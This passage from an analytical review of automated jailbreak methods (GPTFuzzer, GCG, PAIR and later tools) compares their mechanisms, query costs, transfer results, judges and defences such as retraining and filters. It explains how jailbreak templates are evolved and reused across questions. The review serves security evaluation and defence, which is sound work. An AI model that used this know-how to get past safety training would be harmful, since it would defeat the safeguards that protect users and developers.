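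The attack success rate also varies with technical details of the set-up. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and filtering. The rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they removed the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. GPTFuzzer doesn't manipulate individual tokens as GCG does, so some of these details won't affect it, but changing the system message could.

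These criticisms apply mainly to comparisons and precise rates. Beyer and colleagues accept that small, noisy experiments can serve as proofs of concept, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible. A confirmed jailbreak is useful to a developer even if nobody knows how often similar attacks succeed. GPTFuzzer is more reliable for finding jailbreaks than for measuring how safe a model is.

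### How serious is a jailbreak?

GREBE, the kernel tool from Xing's group, assesses how much an attacker could do with a known bug. GPTFuzzer's judge checks only whether a reply contains forbidden content, so a vague answer and a detailed, accurate one both receive a reward of 1. This comparison is inferred from the two designs; Yu and colleagues do not make it.

An example in the 2023 paper shows the difference. In reply to a question about illegal activity, the model's advice was to gather a skilled team and plan carefully. Yu and colleagues consider this a clear jailbreak and use it to explain why moderation software misses such cases. The model did fail to refuse, but its advice would hardly help a criminal.

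Useless answers may be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier studies that found a large share of supposed jailbreaks gave invented or impractical instructions. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, includes a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. A graded score could help a fuzzer favour more serious failures if the judge can tell usable instructions from useless ones. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't show whether a judge can do this, because they count even incorrect instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply.

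There is a good argument for counting useless answers as successful jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer tests whether safety training holds, and a weak model that gives a useless answer has still failed to refuse. A more capable model with the same weakness might give a useful one. This justifies using attack success rate (ASR) to measure failures to refuse, but not how much harm an attacker could do.

Software researchers also tend to count failures without asking how much they matter. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 official vulnerability identifiers that fuzzing papers had cited as evidence of impact. Only 43% were valid and acknowledged by the developers, who had ignored another 20%. Some of the ignored bugs were in abandoned projects, and others were minor faults such as memory leaks in programs that run only briefly.

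### Can developers patch a jailbreak?

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, and check the fix by rerunning the input that caused the crash. A language model has no equivalent lines to change, so developers can instead retrain it to refuse known attacks or put a filter in front of it. Yu and colleagues doubt that retraining could cover every possible jailbreak template.

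PromptFuzz directly tests retraining, though against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Yu, Shao and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples, many of which showed it how to handle conflicting or hostile instructions. The best human-written attack then succeeded against fewer than 5% of the defences, down from about 20%. Before retraining, the fuzzer's best prompts had succeeded against 65% of the defences in the code task and 75% in the phrase task. When the team ran the fuzzer again on the retrained model, its best prompts still succeeded against more than 10% in each task, and its prompts together defeated more than 40%. The team could run the fuzzer only once on the retrained model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

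Retraining therefore helped a great deal but did not remove the weakness. Testing only the old attacks would have made the repair look almost complete, so developers need to search for new attacks after each fix. This is also good practice for software, where patches can be incomplete. But a programmer can sometimes find and remove the underlying fault, while retraining only makes the unwanted behaviour less likely.

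Filters had a similar problem. The team submitted 20 of its best prompts for each task to two commercial detection services. Prompts the fuzzer developed against the original model got through at most 5% of the time, while those developed against the retrained model got through 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the service and task. Yu, Shao and colleagues suggest that the stronger model forced the fuzzer to find less obvious attacks. They propose retraining on the new prompts and repeating the process, but leave open how many rounds it would take or whether the fuzzer would ever stop finding more.

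## GPTFuzzer compared with GCG and PAIR

GPTFuzzer came out in September 2023, between two other methods for automating jailbreaks. Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG in July, and Patrick Chao and colleagues published PAIR in October. The three methods need different kinds of access and produce different kinds of prompt, so success rates alone don't show which is best.

### How GCG and PAIR work

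GCG adds a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, to a forbidden question. The attacker first chooses an opening for the reply that signals agreement. GCG then uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, to estimate which token swaps would make that opening more likely. It tries a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't run GCG on a commercial model. They can only develop a string on an open model and see whether it transfers, meaning it also works on the commercial one.

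PAIR needs access only to the target model's inputs and outputs. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt for a particular question. The target replies, another model scores the reply, and the attacker uses the reply and the score to revise its prompt. A successful attack usually takes about twenty queries. GPTFuzzer does not give the target's replies to the model that rewrites its templates.

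| | GPTFuzzer | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Model weights | Inputs and outputs |
| Feedback | Share of questions that the judge marks as answered | Gradients towards a chosen opening | The target's reply and a score |
| Starting material | Human-written templates | No existing jailbreak | No existing jailbreak |
| Result | Long, readable text | Short string, usually meaningless | Fairly short, readable text |
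| Typical effort | 22 to 359 queries per question on Llama-2 | Hundreds of steps on the attacker's own copy | About 20 queries per question |
| Does one result serve many questions? | Yes | Yes, if developed for that purpose | Usually not |

These differences affect which defences work against each attack. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* found that a filter for improbable text is effective against GCG's strings. A small classifier called Prompt-Guard cut GPTFuzzer's average success rate from 55% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 61% to 53%. With eight defences running together, success rates fell to 0% for GPTFuzzer, 2% for GCG and 17% for PAIR.

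### The cost of an answer and the cost of a template

PAIR uses twenty queries to produce a prompt for one question. GPTFuzzer averaged 178 queries per question on Llama-2 when it started from all 77 human-written templates, but a successful template can be reused with any number of other questions.

Suppose an attacker spends 50,000 queries developing a template that works on 58% of questions, as LLM-Fuzzer's best one did on Llama-2. Using it on n questions takes one further query each, so the cost per answer is:

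(50,000 + n) / 0.58n

The template averages about 860 queries per answer over 100 questions and about 10 over 10,000. If PAIR always succeeds in twenty queries, the template needs fewer queries per answer than PAIR once there are more than roughly 4,700 questions. If PAIR succeeds on only 27% of questions and also uses twenty queries on each failure, that threshold falls to about 1,200.

PAIR's figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how easily someone could get an answer to one question. The number of queries needed to find a template matters more if the developer is worried that someone will post the template online, because everyone else can then use it with one query per question.

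Query counts also leave out much of the computation each attack needs. PAIR calls two other language models for each attempt, whereas GPTFuzzer's judge is small enough to run locally. GCG may test hundreds of candidate strings at each step on the attacker's own hardware. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a run over 160 questions took an average of 338 minutes for GPTFuzzer, 701 for PAIR and 2,162 for GCG. These times are only a rough guide, since they depend partly on delays at commercial services.

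### The transfer experiment

Yu and colleagues compared GPTFuzzer with GCG only on transfer. They ran the fuzzer against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open model with little safety training. They tested each new template with 100 questions on all three models, and added it to the pool only if it worked at least once on every model. Each template took 300 queries, so the budget of 80,000 was enough for about 267 templates.

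The team then tried the five best templates with 100 new questions on those three models and nine others. It compared these templates with GCG, the five best human-written templates and two simpler methods. One of the simpler methods, MasterKey, has ChatGPT reword a good human-written template without feedback. The other adds a phrase of agreement to the question.

At least one of the five templates worked for more than 90% of the questions on Claude 2, and for more than 60% on GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On Llama-2-70B the figure was about 80%, and no rival method reached 20%. Human-written templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG. The questions were new, so luck in picking the best templates can't have inflated these results, though it probably inflated the single-model figures.

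For the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues raised the budget to 150,000 queries and ran the experiment five times. The five best templates together exceeded 80% on seven models that the fuzzer had not attacked, including Llama-2-70B and an early version of Claude. They did worst on Gemini 1.0, perhaps, the team thought, because Google had red-teamed it extensively. The team tested Claude 2 again, but the paper does not list it among the models above 80%.

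This experiment was harder for GCG than for GPTFuzzer. In 2024, the team used GCG with default settings to develop five strings on two Vicuna models, then ranked them by GCG's internal measure. GPTFuzzer could select from about 500 templates by their actual success rates, and had already been run on Llama-2-7B, a close relative of two of the test models.

The experiment also did not test GCG's main strength, attacking a model whose weights are available. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* found that GCG succeeded on 56% of questions on Llama-2 with access to the weights, but on only 33% with strings developed on Vicuna. Plain questions with no jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time.

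Transfer is still a reasonable test for commercial models, since outsiders can't use GCG on them any other way. The results show that GPTFuzzer's templates transferred better than GCG's default strings, but not that GPTFuzzer is better at attacking open models.

The templates may have succeeded largely because they were developed on three models at once. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* developed prompts on Vicuna alone and tried them on seven other models. Success rates averaged 36% for GPTFuzzer, 38% for PAIR and 34% for GCG, compared with 39% for plain questions.

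Neither GPTFuzzer paper tests PAIR, so a comparison of all three methods has to come from other researchers. The first paper predates PAIR, and the 2024 version only cites it as one of the methods that jailbreak a model over several rounds of conversation.

### Independent comparisons

In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested all three methods on ten models, using settings from the original papers and GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge. GPTFuzzer had an average success rate of 65%, PAIR 63% and GCG 47%. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* used GPT-4 as its judge and allowed up to 50 rewrites per question, or 500 steps for GCG. In that study, PAIR had the highest success rate at 61%, followed by GCG at 57% and GPTFuzzer at 55%.

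However, GCG's average in the second study covers only the five open models, while the averages for GPTFuzzer and PAIR also include three commercial ones. On the open models alone, GPTFuzzer and PAIR both averaged 53%, slightly below GCG.

Five models appear in both studies. In each cell below, the first figure comes from Zhou and colleagues and the second from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*:

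| Target | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93% / 79% | 99% / 76% | 94% / 87% |
| ChatGLM3 | 85% / 88% | 96% / 54% | 34% / 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 31% / 41% | 27% / 48% | 46% / 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% / 85% | 19% / 62% | 12% / not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0% / 41% | 20% / 80% | 0% / not tested |

The two studies' overall rankings differ, but in both, GCG did best on Llama-2, GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 and PAIR on GPT-4. But the success rates were very different. PAIR scored 20% on GPT-4 in one study and 80% in the other, though both used the June 2023 version.

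In a newer comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), whether GPTFuzzer or GCG scored higher depended on how tries were counted. GPTFuzzer averaged 49% across six models. GCG averaged 43% when only one try per question counted, and 50% when it could use its full allowance of queries.

### Why the results differ

The choice of questions explains part of the gap on GPT-4. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, GPT-4 already answered plain questions 38% of the time, partly because some of them hardly deserve a refusal. On Llama-3, GPTFuzzer did worse than asking directly, scoring 31% against 39% for plain questions. Llama-3 may have learned to recognise jailbreak templates and refuse whatever they contain.

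Judges differ too. In PandaGuard, Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looks for refusal phrases with judges based on language models. Agreement between the two kinds was barely better than chance, at 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their benchmark includes GCG and PAIR but not GPTFuzzer, so it can't rank all three.

A method's own judge can also affect its score. If GPTFuzzer stops at a false success and a stricter judge later rejects the reply, the attempt counts as a failure. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer's judge on 400 replies labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless ones. This may have reduced GPTFuzzer's successes in their comparison, but they don't examine whether it did.

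PAIR's results probably depend heavily on the model that writes its prompts. *LJ-Bench* (2026), which covers ten attacks on Gemini and GPT models, found PAIR the most effective. But in *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker and gave PAIR 120 attempts per request. It succeeded on only 7% to 21% of requests across four target models. When the same attacker wrote 120 separate prompts without any feedback, it succeeded on 27% to 49%. A small attacker may be unable to make good use of the target's replies, although the study doesn't test larger ones.

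Finally, benchmarks often rely on new implementations of old attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers. The average success rate was almost the same as in the original papers, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. GPTFuzzer's two-point lead over PAIR in Zhou and colleagues' averages is therefore too small to be strong evidence that it is the better attack.

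On this evidence, GCG is a strong option when the tester has the model's weights, and PAIR is a strong option when the tester cares about one question on a commercial model. GPTFuzzer is most useful for finding templates that work on many questions.

### Automated red teaming in 2026

Newer methods train the attacker rather than keeping it fixed. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write jailbreaks before the attack begins. Hu and colleagues also keep training the attacker during the attack. After each batch of prompts, their system adjusts a small set of added weights to favour the prompts that came closest to success. It resets these weights before the next request.

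This raised the average success rate from 56% to 72% with the same 120 attempts. The comparison is a fair test of the idea because both versions started with the same attacker and only one learned. Red-TTT also learns from near misses, which GPTFuzzer discards, because its graded score credits partial compliance.

Some other methods disguise the question itself, which GPTFuzzer does not do. ReNeLLM, which Peng Ding and colleagues introduced in 2023, rewords the question and places it in a new setting. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, ReNeLLM scored 38% on GPT-4 and GPTFuzzer scored 0%. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) aims to reduce the number of queries that fuzzing needs.

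Success rates against recent models vary widely. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes an automated method that succeeded on 95.5% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 14% to 23% at the two lowest reasoning settings and 0% at medium. In the medium test, OpenAI's service rejected most prompts with an error before the model replied. The researchers suspect that a separate safety system blocked them. If so, the 0% is weak evidence about the effect of the model's own training.

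PAIR still works on some recent models. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' resistance to PAIR from 0 to 100. Claude 4.5 scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 75, but Gemini 3 scored 20, even though it scored 95 against a collection of ready-made jailbreaks.

Reusable jailbreaks, the kind GPTFuzzer looks for, still exist. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its searches, which did not use GPTFuzzer, found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

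There appears to be no published test of GPTFuzzer itself on the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, where GPTFuzzer succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4o and 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. GCG succeeded on 1% to 2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. GPTFuzzer's original seeds date from 2023, and developers have had years to train against them. Since its results depend heavily on its seeds, a fair test on current models would also need to try newer seeds.
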